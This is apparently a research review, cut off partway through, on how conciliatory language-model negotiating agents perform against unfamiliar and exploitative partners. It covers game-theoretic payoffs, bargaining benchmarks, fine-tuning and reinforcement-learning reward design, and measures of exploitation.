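# Robustness of conciliatory language agents against unseen and exploitative bargaining partners

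## Conciliatory agents, their possible partners, and how exploitation is measured

A language agent is a software system, built around a large language model, that sends messages, makes offers, and accepts or refuses offers on someone's behalf. A conciliatory agent tends to concede or cooperate to reach agreement and avoid damaging conflict. Research on its robustness examines what happens to that disposition, and to the interests the agent serves, when it meets a partner it didn't encounter in training, perhaps one that tries to exploit it. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* follows the economist Thomas Schelling in counting any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources as bargaining, which includes litigation and diplomacy as well as haggling over a used bicycle.

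The argument for building conciliatory agents is that failing to agree can leave both sides worse off. If a buyer would pay up to 120 dollars and a seller would accept 80, trading creates a surplus of 40 dollars, which they lose if they hold out and the talks fail. Larger disputes can do more harm than a missed sale. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with severe suffering that advanced AI might cause, lists several ways capable agents could end up in a conflict that leaves both worse off. Each side may overestimate its own resolve relative to the other's. They may be unable to bind themselves to a deal, or may already have committed to incompatible demands. One may mistake an innocent act for an attack and punish it. Intelligence alone may not remove these causes, so the group wants developers to design systems that are more cooperative from the start.

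It is less certain that conceding readily makes agreement more likely. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 price negotiations among five leading models. The most accommodating buying style was associated with the smallest share of the surplus and the fewest completed deals. The most successful model opened far above its cost and then conceded enough to close the deal. The models differ in many ways besides their readiness to concede, so the tournament does not prove that conceding lost the deals, but it is evidence against the assumption that an agent must choose between a good price and a high chance of agreement. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, a 2026 comparison of people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents, the statistical agents earned the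 most, but their partners frequently rejected their aggressive proposals.

### Three ways to make an agent conciliatory

The easiest way to make an agent conciliatory is to write the disposition into its prompt. In *SODE*, a set of tests for social behaviour in language agents, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) made what they call resilient cooperators by telling a model to remain cooperative and resist retaliating. Prompting does not change the model itself, so the disposition lasts only as long as the model keeps following the instruction as the partner's messages accumulate.

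In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had one model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 simulated games against nine kinds of opponent. They kept the replies that chose cooperation and justified it by the common good, whatever the opponent had done, and discarded those that reasoned about retaliation. They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, by training it further on the remaining replies, so its training examples did not teach it to retaliate. Placed among four unmodified teammates, the fine-tuned agent raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. This was more than Kimi-K2 achieved with a cooperative prompt, but less than a prompted Gemini-3.1-Pro, a much stronger model. The comparison measures how well each agent persuades its teammates, which is not quite the same as how firmly it holds to cooperation itself.

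In reinforcement learning, developers let the agent play and adjust it to favor actions that lead to higher reward. What the agent learns depends on whether that reward counts only its own payoff or its partner's as well. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on their own payoff alone became greedy. When they rewarded each agent with the sum of both players' payoffs, the agents cooperated and earned close to the maximum when playing one another. However, a point that passes from the agent to its partner leaves the sum unchanged, so this training gives the agent no reason to guard its own share. Other methods, such as Advantage Alignment, train agents to reciprocate.

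An agent may also be conciliatory without anyone intending it. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias toward cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of recent models and prompts.

### The partners

How much a conciliatory agent earns depends on its partner, and a developer cannot assume that other companies' models will behave like its own. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers over 51,906 game trials. It found that the models played alike when their interests were purely opposed but differed when cooperation was possible.

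The easiest partner to arrange is a copy of the agent. Researchers call play between copies self-play, and play between separately trained agents cross-play. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, argue for cross-play because two firms may train negotiators independently, and those negotiators may first meet after they are deployed. Copies share every habit, including the bad ones, so good results in self-play may not predict how an agent does with strangers. In an early use of both tests on negotiating language models, Davidson (2024) compared six models and found that even the most powerful sometimes lost to weaker opponents.

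Any partner that the agent did not meet during training is a held-out partner. It may be perfectly friendly. A hardball negotiator is less so: it makes extreme demands and concedes little or nothing. A scripted exploiter follows a fixed greedy rule, such as always defecting, and a learned exploiter is a partner that researchers train to earn as much as it can against one fixed agent. (There are also extortion strategies, which cooperate just often enough to keep the other side paying.)

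Learned exploiters are a harder test than scripted ones, because a script tries only one way of cheating. For example, an agent might forgive a single defection and retaliate only after two in a row. A partner that always defects can exploit this agent only twice before it retaliates, but one that defects every other round never triggers retaliation. A learner that plays enough games is likely to find that pattern.

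### Two kinds of game

A partner exploits an agent when it gains at the agent's expense because the agent cooperates or concedes without return. Exploitation looks different in the two families of games that researchers use. In a social dilemma, each side gains by acting selfishly, but both lose if both do so. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version below, the agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

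| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns the agent one point more than cooperating, whether the partner cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the partner. But if both defect, each earns 1 instead of the 3 they would each have earned if both had cooperated.

When the game is repeated, players can respond to earlier moves. Always-cooperate and always-defect make the same move every round, whatever the partner does. Tit-for-tat, the simplest form of reciprocity, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The three strategies earn the following totals over ten rounds, again with the agent's first.

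| Agent's strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30, 30 | 0, 40 | 30, 30 |
| Always-defect | 40, 0 | 10, 10 | 13, 9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30, 30 | 9, 13 | 30, 30 |

Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat loses only the first round, while always-cooperate loses every round. The two behave identically with a friendly partner, so a test that includes only friendly partners cannot show whether an agent is protected against exploitation.

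A bargaining problem is a situation in which several agreements would benefit every party, but the parties prefer different ones. Suppose two parties can divide 100 dollars if they agree and get nothing if they do not. In each round, the agent names the sum it wants, then the partner does the same, and they have a deal once the two sums add up to no more than 100 dollars. The agent starts at 90 dollars and lowers its demand by 10 dollars each round.

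When the agent bargains with a copy of itself, both demands fall from 90 to 50, and the two close in the fifth round with 50 dollars each. A partner who also starts at 90 and matches each concession as the agent makes it reaches the same split in the same round. But the game between copies does not show what happens when a partner asks for 90 and never moves. The agent keeps conceding until its demand reaches 10 in the ninth round, and the deal closes with 10 dollars for the agent and 90 for the partner.

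Real models do the same thing in a less orderly way. In one negotiation described in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model without bargaining training had to buy an item listed at $275 and had a target price of $209. It opened at $209, the seller resisted, and it eventually paid the full $275.

The remedy that works in the prisoner's dilemma does not carry over directly to bargaining. If an agent that matches concessions meets a partner that never moves, neither gives way and both get nothing. When the partner truly will not accept less than 90 dollars, the agent does better to concede and take the remaining 10. But conceding is a mistake if the partner demands 90 only because it has learned that the agent always gives in, and would otherwise have settled for 50. The agent may not be able to tell these cases apart. Bargaining also poses a further problem,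 since two agents that both want to be fair may disagree about which division is fair.

### What to measure

Any conciliatory agent that meets strangers can be tested on three things: whether it still cooperates with those who cooperate, how much it loses to an exploiter compared with what it could have secured, and how much it takes from a partner who cooperates unconditionally.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, supplied measures close to these for small game-playing networks. Write S(X, Y) for the average reward that an agent of type X earns against a partner of type Y, and D for a defector. Their measure of safety is

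S(X, D) − S(D, D),

that is, what the agent earns against a defector minus what it would have earned there by defecting itself. In the ten-round game above, always-cooperate scores 0 − 10 = −10 and tit-for-tat 9 − 10 = −1.

They applied the measure to Coins, a game in which two players move around a grid picking up coins. A player gains one point for every coin they pick up and loses two when the other player takes one of theirs. The reciprocator in the table is their own agent, which extends tit-for-tat to games where no single move counts as defection. It estimates how much the partner has gained by departing from cooperative play and, once that gain passes a threshold, defects for long enough to cancel it.

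| Agent in Coins | With a copy | Against a defector | Safety | From a cooperator | Left to the cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −56 | −58 | 68 | 68 |
| Defector | 2 | 2 | 0 | 109 | −56 |
| Reciprocator | 63 | −14 | −16 | 69 | 65 |

The reciprocator does slightly worse with its own kind but avoids most of the cooperator's loss. Lerer and Peysakhovich also froze each agent and trained a new, selfish network against it as a learned exploiter. This network learned to exploit the cooperator but to cooperate with the reciprocator, because cheating the reciprocator did not increase its reward.

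To tell whether an agent cooperates with cooperative strangers, one has to compare its results in self-play with its results against agents from other training runs or model families, because the column for copies covers only self-play. A large drop from self-play means that the cooperation depended on shared habits.

An agent's loss to an exploiter is measured against what it could have earned by acting differently, so the measurement is only as reliable as the estimate of that alternative. In the prisoner's dilemma the alternative is clear, because an agent can guarantee itself at least 1 point a round by defecting. In bargaining it depends on what the partner would have accepted, which the experimenter sometimes knows but the agent rarely does.

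How much an agent takes from an unconditional cooperator measures its aggression. Without this measure, the defector in Coins would look like the best protected of the three agents, with a perfect safety score. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a reasoning model, one that writes out its thinking before it acts, play thirty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that always cooperated. The model had no special training for conciliation. Its average probability of defecting rose from 0.60 in the first ten rounds to 0.92 in the next ten and 0.98 in the last ten. The paper scores this as optimal play, which it is for the model's own payoff. But the partner had done nothing to provoke it, and an agent that exploits harmless partners is a poor choice for anyone who wants less conflict.

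The same model did badly against tit-for-tat, where lasting cooperation scores highest. Its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73 because it increasingly mistook the reciprocating program for one that always defects. An agent can therefore be aggressive toward harmless partners and still fail to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner that is willing to cooperate.

### A robust disposition and a robust payoff

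A disposition is robust if it persists under pressure. Always-cooperate is as robust as possible because no betrayal changes it, but it earns nothing against a defector. Tit-for-tat stops cooperating with a defector after one bad round and keeps most of what it could have earned. So an agent that "stayed cooperative" against hostile partners may have succeeded or failed, depending on how much its owner lost as a result.

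Jung and colleagues measure the disposition directly, partly because identical scores can come from very different strategies. One measure is an agent's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. The difference averaged −0.03 for the models they class as instruction-tuned, which developers train mainly to follow requests, so on average these models cooperated about equally with both kinds of partner. For reasoning models it was +0.29. Another measure compares how often an agent cooperates after mutual cooperation with how often it does so just after being betrayed. Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.28, meaning it cooperated more after a betrayal. Against extortionate partners, however, the reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection, with low payoffs on both sides. All five models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, so the averages may not hold for the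 largest systems.

Total welfare, the sum of both sides' payoffs, can completely hide the exploitation of one agent. When a cooperator meets a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, the pair earns 4 points a round, twice what two defectors earn, but all 4 go to the defector. Piche and colleagues report the same effect in a game where players divide items they value differently. Two defectors earned 82.5 each, or 165 together. A defector and an unconditional cooperator earned 210 together, but the cooperator got only 68.3, less than it would have earned by defecting. In the division of 100 dollars, total welfare is even less informative, because a split of 10 to 90 has the same total as an even one.

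The rate of completed deals can also hide exploitation. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a trained buyer against a strong seller it had never faced. Some other models closed more deals than the trained buyer did, often by making concessions that reduced their own gains. Exploitation is visible only when each side's payoff is reported separately and compared with what that side could have obtained.

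## General-purpose assistants facing rigid counterparts

Many language agents that bargain for people will be general assistants that nobody trained to bargain, and these tend to make concessions. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared language models with 216 human participants. The models favored conservative trades but, as a group, gained about as much surplus as the humans did. Because the models were trading with each other, this result, like one from self-play, does not show how they would do against a partner who concedes nothing in return.

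### The accommodating buyer

Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament that paired each of five models with every other and with itself, as both buyer and seller, over the same 600 products. Each side knew only its own reservation price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. A mutually profitable deal existed for only 400 of the products, so the right outcome for the other 200 was to walk away. The models made binding offers through a separate command, so that no one could mistake a price mentioned in conversation for an offer. Talks lasted at most ten rounds.

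The table gives each model's average share of the surplus when a profitable deal was possible, first counting only completed deals and then counting failed talks as zero.

| Model | Buyer, completed deals | Buyer, all talks | Seller, completed deals | Seller, all talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
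| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash was the accommodating buyer. It gave up a fraction of 0.67 of its remaining room each round, against 0.47 for o3 in the same role. By this measure, a buyer with a limit of 120 dollars who moves from 80 to 100 has conceded half. Gemini-2.5-Flash also had the shortest talks and closed 86.4% of the possible deals, the lowest rate of any buyer. When it bought from o3, it kept only 11.6% of the surplus. This happened even though the five models were all instructed to open aggressively and make smaller concessions as they went.

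Bergemann and colleagues attribute the low share to quick concessions. When the buyer's offer jumps, the seller learns that the buyer can pay more and has no need to probe. This does not explain the lost deals, because the concession rate comes only from talks that ended in a valid deal. They link the low deal rate to Gemini-2.5-Flash walking away more often. The model may simply be a poor buyer that concedes too fast in some talks and leaves others too early.

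Conceding quickly did not hurt every model. As a seller, o3 had the highest concession rate of the five models, 0.55, but still took the largest share because it opened at 3.04 times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the closest to a rigid seller. It conceded 0.43 per round and took 72.6% of the surplus, but this came with the lowest deal rate among sellers, 91.7%.

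The clearest exploitation occurred in talks where no profitable deal existed. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own cost in 11.5% of these talks and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 9.5%, although both could have avoided the loss by walking away. o3 never sold below cost when the buyer was a copy of itself.

### Training a model to hold out, then to close

The second half of the study tests whether training can correct the habit. Bergemann and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, negotiate with copies of itself, then fine-tuned the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on a filtered set of the transcripts. They trained these models further with reinforcement learning, bargaining against GPT-4.1. For testing, they added a held-out partner, o3-mini. Some of the results against o3-mini follow.

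| Against o3-mini | Before training | After the examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer: share of surplus | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller: deal rate | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B seller: sales at a loss when no good deal existed | 4.00% | 0.25% | 6.50% |

The examples made the models hold out for better terms, and the gain carried over to the unfamiliar partner. Reinforcement learning then reversed most of the change. Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the reward, which was

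R = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + utility.

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The first two reward well-formed commands. The third penalizes an agent for accepting a deal worse than one it had already refused, or for proposing terms worse than those its partner had refused. Utility is the agent's share of the surplus if it closes a deal, and zero otherwise.

Take a seller whose cost is 80 dollars. One buyer would pay up to 120, and another can pay no more than 70.

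| What the seller does | Real gain | Utility reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sells to the first buyer for 100 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Sells to the first buyer for 84 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Walks away from the first buyer | 0 | 0 |
| Sells to the second buyer for 70 | −10 | 0 |
| Walks away from the second buyer | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, a sensible refusal and a loss of 10 dollars earn the same reward. The consistency term does not separate them, because a seller can lower its price steadily until it sells at a loss without contradicting an earlier refusal. The seller does not know which buyer it faces. Accepting the last offer earns more reward than walking away if the buyer is the first one, and no less if it is the second, so training favors accepting.

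The learning method can strengthen this effect. The model makes eight attempts at each negotiation, and the method scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If six attempts walk away from the first buyer, two sell for 84 dollars, and the other reward terms are equal, the sales score about +1.73 and the refusals about −0.58. The scores would be the same if the two sales were at 100 dollars, because the division cancels the size of the gain. When most attempts fail, a poor deal is therefore reinforced as strongly as a good one. With the second buyer, the utility reward is zero in all eight attempts, so it favors neither accepting nor refusing and does not correct a habit of accepting that the model learned elsewhere.

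The smaller model's sales at a loss fit this account, but the 14B seller kept such sales at or below 0.25% throughout. The 8B buyer's results fit less well. It closed 69.5% of its possible deals with o3-mini both before and after reinforcement learning, but its share of the surplus fell by two thirds. An incentive to close more deals cannot explain a worse price on the same number of deals. The other reward terms, worth up to 1.5 together, may have made the model bargain less well.

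Holding out sometimes earned less than conceding. After training on the examples, the sellers' share of the surplus stayed below 70% in every price range, so the 14B seller, which reached a deal in 41% of its talks with o3-mini, captured at most about 28% of the available surplus. After reinforcement learning, it conceded more but reached a deal in 95.5% of talks. It took 37.8% of the surplus in those deals, or about 36% overall. By the same calculation, the 8B buyer's overall share fell from about 25% to 8% after reinforcement learning.

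Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals beyond the agent's limit, which would separate the last two rows of the table. They also suggest training against more varied partners and teaching the model to respect its limit before rewarding it for a good price.

### Measuring the distance from good play

A tournament ranks models against one another but doesn't measure how far even the best of them is from playing well. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests models in auctions, markets and public goods games simple enough for the experimenters to calculate a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The models conceded more than they would have in equilibrium, gave way to anchoring and pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes.

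A departure from equilibrium is not always a weakness. A public goods game is a social dilemma like the prisoner's dilemma, but with more players. They pay into a common pot that grows and is then shared out. In equilibrium everyone keeps their money, but they would all be better off if everyone contributed. Contributing becomes a weakness when a model keeps doing it for partners who don't, and the paper also tests models against adversarial opponents.

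In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues have models divide a set of items that each side values differently. From the results they estimate a larger game, in which each player picks a model to negotiate, and find its equilibria. This is a useful test for an agent that concedes readily. Such an agent may score well on average against a fixed group of partners, but an opponent free to choose its negotiator will pick one that profits from those concessions.

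The most detailed measurements come from *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, replaces the second language model with a program that draws a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. In each round the program moves some fraction of the way toward its reservation price, further if it is urgent and less if it is aggressive. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but cannot change them. Because the experimenters know the program's rule, they can calculate what an optimal negotiator would have earned.

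Thirteen models each took part in 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no profitable deal. Twelve of the models closed at least 95% of the possible deals, but their shares of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed the most deals, 99.9%, and took 52% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and took 69%. All twelve did better than a simple script that gave up 30% of its remaining room to concede with every offer, which took 39%. The thirteenth model, the older GPT-4o-mini, closed barely half of the possible deals and took 19%.

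Most models earned least against the version of the program that plays hardball and sends pressuring messages. Tone mattered even without hardball. Zhang and colleagues compared partners whose messages hinted at their true stance with partners whose messages gave little away. All 13 models took a smaller share when they had the hints, although an ideal negotiator would profit from them. The drop ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points and was statistically clear for nine models. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to warm messages that drew excessive concessions and pressuring ones that made the models' play brittle. The drop was smaller for all 11 models that they retested with real Amazon products, where the agent could see a public reference price.

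### Knowing what the partner wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant bargains better when it understands its partner better. Qwen3-235B played both sides of a simulated car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and color. Each side had its own private weights for the terms, and in some conditions one or both received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. Utility in the table runs from 0, the point at which a party would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

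| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. With 100 trials per condition, the seller's loss is within what chance could produce, but the buyer's gain is well outside it. A seller who used the information well would have gained while the buyer lost.

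The model understood what it had read. Cosentino and colleagues extracted its beliefs about the partner from its written reasoning and checked them against the true weights. By the middle of the talks, informed agents scored above roughly 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. To see how the agents used these beliefs, the researchers compared each offer with the one before it. They checked whether the new offer moved toward what the agent believed its partner wanted, and whether it also improved the terms that mattered most to the agent. A good trade does both, as when a seller adds a warranty that the buyer values and raises the price. On turns when an agent moved toward its partner, its own gain was typically near zero or negative.

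When the two sides preferred different options on the car's model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers did not make up for this on price. The average price differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller yielded on the model or interior and deals where the buyer did. The final price followed the first price named much more closely than it followed either side's weights. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) likewise found across several bargaining games that opening offers strongly predict final agreements.

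Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down something to give and something to ask for in return before making each offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final contracts were no more efficient, and the share of failed talks between informed agents rose from 13% to 20%. The agents could state individual trades but did not coordinate a series of them.

This matters for any plan to protect a conciliatory agent by having it recognize what kind of partner it faces, because an agent may correctly conclude that its partner is a hardball negotiator and still keep conceding. The car sale is only indirect evidence, since knowing a partner's tastes is different from knowing whether it is bluffing. TERMS-Bench tests the point more directly. In one condition, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent the exact probability of each partner type given the partner's behavior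 so far. In another, they told it the partner's actual limit, urgency and stance. They then measured how much each kind of information narrowed the gap between the agent's earnings and those of an optimal program.

For Claude Opus 4.7, the exact probabilities closed 1% of the gap. Knowing the partner's actual limit closed a further 130%, so the model beat the reference program, which is an approximation that works with a limited set of prices. Grok 4.20 showed a similar pattern, with 18% and 82%. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the probabilities and gained little from knowing the limit, and 98% of its gap remained. The stronger models can exploit the partner's limit once they know it, but they have trouble choosing an offer while they are unsure of it, as is normal in bargaining.

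### Too willing to concede, or not skilled enough

An assistant may do badly because it is too willing to concede or because it bargains poorly. These problems have different remedies, but a low share of the surplus does not show which one is the cause. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 30 models and 5,000 games, found that more capable models increase the joint gains and take more from weaker partners. This suggests that skill matters a great deal, although more capable models might also be less willing to concede.

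Some errors are plainly failures of skill. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models buy and sell a house in self-play. The seller would accept as little as 225,000 dollars and the buyer would pay up to 235,000. Human pairs typically settled at 230,000. Several models revealed their minimum early when selling, against their instructions. Shah and colleagues also varied each side's outside options and time pressure across six scenarios. With full background information, GPT-4o-mini's typical price was 225,000, the seller's minimum, in all six, including the one in which the seller held the advantage. A general willingness to concede would not produce this result, because buyer and seller were the same model and should have met near the middle if both were equally willing.

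The role matters in the other studies too. Gemini-2.5-Flash was the weakest buyer in its tournament but nearly level with GPT-4.1 as a seller. In the car sale, the seller accommodated, while the same model as the buyer held back from what it believed the seller wanted. A model may therefore be conciliatory in one role but not another, and a test in only one role can miss this.

Talks with no profitable deal help show whether an agent's low share comes from losing track of its own limit, because an agent with that problem will sometimes accept a loss. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly when a profitable deal was possible but reliably refused when none was, so confusion about its own limit is unlikely to explain its low share. GLM-5.1, by contrast, bargained hard when a profitable deal was possible but sometimes broke its own limit when none was. An agent that compromises quickly may prefer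 a fast agreement, or it may not realize that more was available.

When told their partner's true limit, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 took the extra surplus, so unwillingness to press a partner had not held them back. GPT-4o-mini did not take it, but it fails to close nearly half of its possible deals, so it is hardly too eager to agree.

The Qwen3 experiment comes closest to changing only the model's disposition, but it only partly separates the effect of disposition from that of bargaining skill. After training on the examples, the 14B seller took a larger share and lost more than half of its deals, as expected if it had become less willing to concede. The 8B buyer also took a larger share, but it closed more deals, rising from 57.0% to 69.5% against o3-mini. Greater firmness alone would not produce more agreements, so this model had probably also learned to bargain better.

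## A model trained to keep cooperating after betrayal

Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to hold out for better terms. Hsing and colleagues instead trained the same model to keep cooperating whatever the other side did. Most of their experiments test whether the trained agent can win over the agents around it, but the payoffs of their game also let us work out how it fares against an exploiter.

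### The game and its scripted opponents

The Red-Black Game is a prisoner's dilemma between two teams, which have five members each in most of the experiments. In each round, the members of a team tell one another what they think and then vote, and the majority decides whether the team plays black (cooperate) or red (defect). Each cell lists the team's own points first.

| | Other team cooperates | Other team defects |
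|---|---|---|
| Team cooperates | 3, 3 | −6, 6 |
| Team defects | 6, −6 | −3, −3 |

The game has ten rounds. Points are multiplied by 3 in round 5, by 5 in round 8 and by 10 in round 10. The multipliers for all ten rounds add up to 25, so the last round accounts for two fifths of the stakes. Some versions of the game are abstract, while others present the same choice as a decision about climate funds, vaccines or tariffs. Five of these framings were used for training and three for testing.

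To generate the data, Hsing and colleagues had the other team follow fixed scripts. They list ten, but two make the same moves, which leaves nine distinct opponents. One always cooperates, one always defects, and one cooperates at random about 80% of the time. Three defect for a stretch near the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Another cooperates once and never again, and another defects only in the three rounds with multipliers. Only the ninth, which plays tit-for-tat, responds to what the team does.

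### Training examples without retaliation

The teacher model, Kimi-K2, wrote the examples under instructions that each reply appeal to the common good, answer earlier speakers, and end with a vote to cooperate. Hsing and colleagues state that one purpose was to keep the student from learning tit-for-tat. In the sample reply they print, an adviser argues that consistent cooperation makes it easier for a team that has defected to cooperate again.

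They then scored the data with a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × adherence + 0.3 × welfare + 0.2 × influence + 0.2 × robustness.

Adherence is the share of rounds in which the team cooperated. Welfare is the two teams' combined total, rescaled from 0 to 1. Influence is how often the other team cooperated in the round after the team cooperated, with a bonus when the other team switched from defection. Robustness is how often the team cooperated in the round after the other team defected.

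The table applies this formula and the payoffs to three simple strategies, each facing a team that always defects. The figures are calculations from the published rules, not experimental results.

| Team's strategy | Team's points | Exploiter's points | Combined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −150 | +150 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Tit-for-tat | −78 | −66 | −144 | 0.04 |
| Always defect | −75 | −75 | −150 | 0 |

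A team that always cooperates loses 6 points per round, or 150 over 25 rounds, all of which goes to the exploiter. If the team always defects, each side loses 3 points per round, or 75 in total. Moving from full defection to full cooperation therefore raises the combined total by 150 but doubles the team's loss. The score ranks the three strategies in the reverse order of what they earn for the team. Training on the sum of both players' rewards has the same problem.

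The robustness term measures how often an agent cooperates after its partner defects, so the name fits only if the goal is to protect the agent's disposition to cooperate. Affonso uses the same rate to sort models into types, and a strict reciprocator must keep it below 10%, which rules out any agent with a perfect robustness score.

The influence term is also flawed, because eight of the nine scripts ignore the team's behavior. If one of these scripts defects early and then cooperates, a team that cooperates throughout earns the bonus for having "influenced" it, even though the script would have changed however the team responded. The data thus contain many cases in which patience appears to win over a hostile partner, but patience caused the change in few of them.

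### What a higher cooperation rate costs

In the headline result, one trained agent raised its team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. This result comes from the main experiments, which Hsing and colleagues say use the opponent that always defects. That opponent was also one of the scripts that produced the training data, so it was not held out, and the partners new to the agent were its teammates.

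Against that opponent, for every round the team switches from defecting to cooperating, it loses another 3 points and the exploiter gains another 9, before multipliers. If the team's cooperative choices fall evenly across the rounds, the rise in cooperation lowers its expected total from about −94 to −122 and raises the exploiter's from about −19 to +65. The combined total improves from −113 to −57. These are again calculations, but they show why the cooperation rate is not evidence of protection.

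Whether this counts as a failure depends on whose interests the agent should serve. In two of the test framings, a trade dispute and the sharing of computer processors, the agents' instructions are to maximize the total for both sides. Cooperating with a permanent defector is then correct, because it gives the best combined total available. An agent that bargains for an owner usually has a narrower goal, and these two framings do not test how the trained model would act with one.

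Constant cooperation could also pay if it changed the other team's behavior. From the payoff table, a team that always cooperates does better than it would under mutual defection once the other side cooperates in more than a third of the rounds, counted by their multipliers. This is a fairly low bar, but a partner can look cooperative and still miss it. The script that defects only in rounds 5, 8 and 10 cooperates 70% of the time, yet those three rounds carry 18 of the 25 units of weight. A team that always cooperates with it finishes on −87, and the script on +129. (Tit-for-tat does hardly better, at −81, since it also cooperates in all three of the expensive rounds.)

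Real partners may well turn to exploitation once they realize that nothing they do will provoke a response. Das and Dube matched a reasoning model with a program that always cooperates. In one game, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in all 23 that remained. Das and Dube also followed the model's written reasoning sentence by sentence in the fourteenth round of a game. The model decided to defect as few as five sentences after it concluded that its partner always cooperated.

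### How far persuasion reaches

Hsing and colleagues attribute the trained agents' effect to persuasion. A majority of five is three votes, so a single trained agent needs at least two teammates to vote with it. To test whether the agents' arguments mattered, they let the trained agents vote but not speak. Cooperation fell back toward the untrained level in every team composition tested, and the combined total was zero or negative.

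That is good evidence that the arguments matter, and that neither an extra cooperative vote nor the example it sets is enough. It is less clear who the opponent was in this test. One muted team finished with a combined total of 0 while cooperating 50% of the time. Against a team that always defects, a total of 0 requires cooperation in every round, so the opponent cannot have been one that always defects. Hsing and colleagues also don't name the opponent for the teams that mixed trained agents with LLaMA and Mistral models. Those teams test whether the arguments work across model families, but without the opponent's moves, nobody can convert their cooperation rates into gains or losses.

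The effect of a single advocate also varies with the setting. In the trade dispute, one trained agent in a team of five raised cooperation only from 32% to 36%, while two raised it to 72%. The same proportion of trained agents, one in five, had more effect in larger teams. It raised cooperation to 98% or more in teams of ten or fifteen, perhaps because each argument reaches more listeners, some of whom then repeat it.

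Some of the change persisted when Hsing and colleagues replaced a team's trained members with untrained ones after the team had reached stable, high cooperation. Cooperation dropped from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that had one trained member, and from 100% to 82.5% in teams that had three. They interpret this as partial adoption of the norm. But the agents also see a record of earlier rounds, and a model may continue a cooperative pattern it finds there without having adopted the norm. The paper again does not name the opponent.

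In all these tests, the trained agent persuaded only agents on its own side. The opponent in the main experiments is a script that always defects, whatever the trained agent says, so successful persuasion there leads the agent's teammates into larger losses. Supporting the persuasion defense would require an experiment in which the trained agent argues with the opposing team and that team can respond. Hsing and colleagues leave open whether the arguments would hold up against strategic deception by adversarial agents.

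### Trading under an exploiter's prompt

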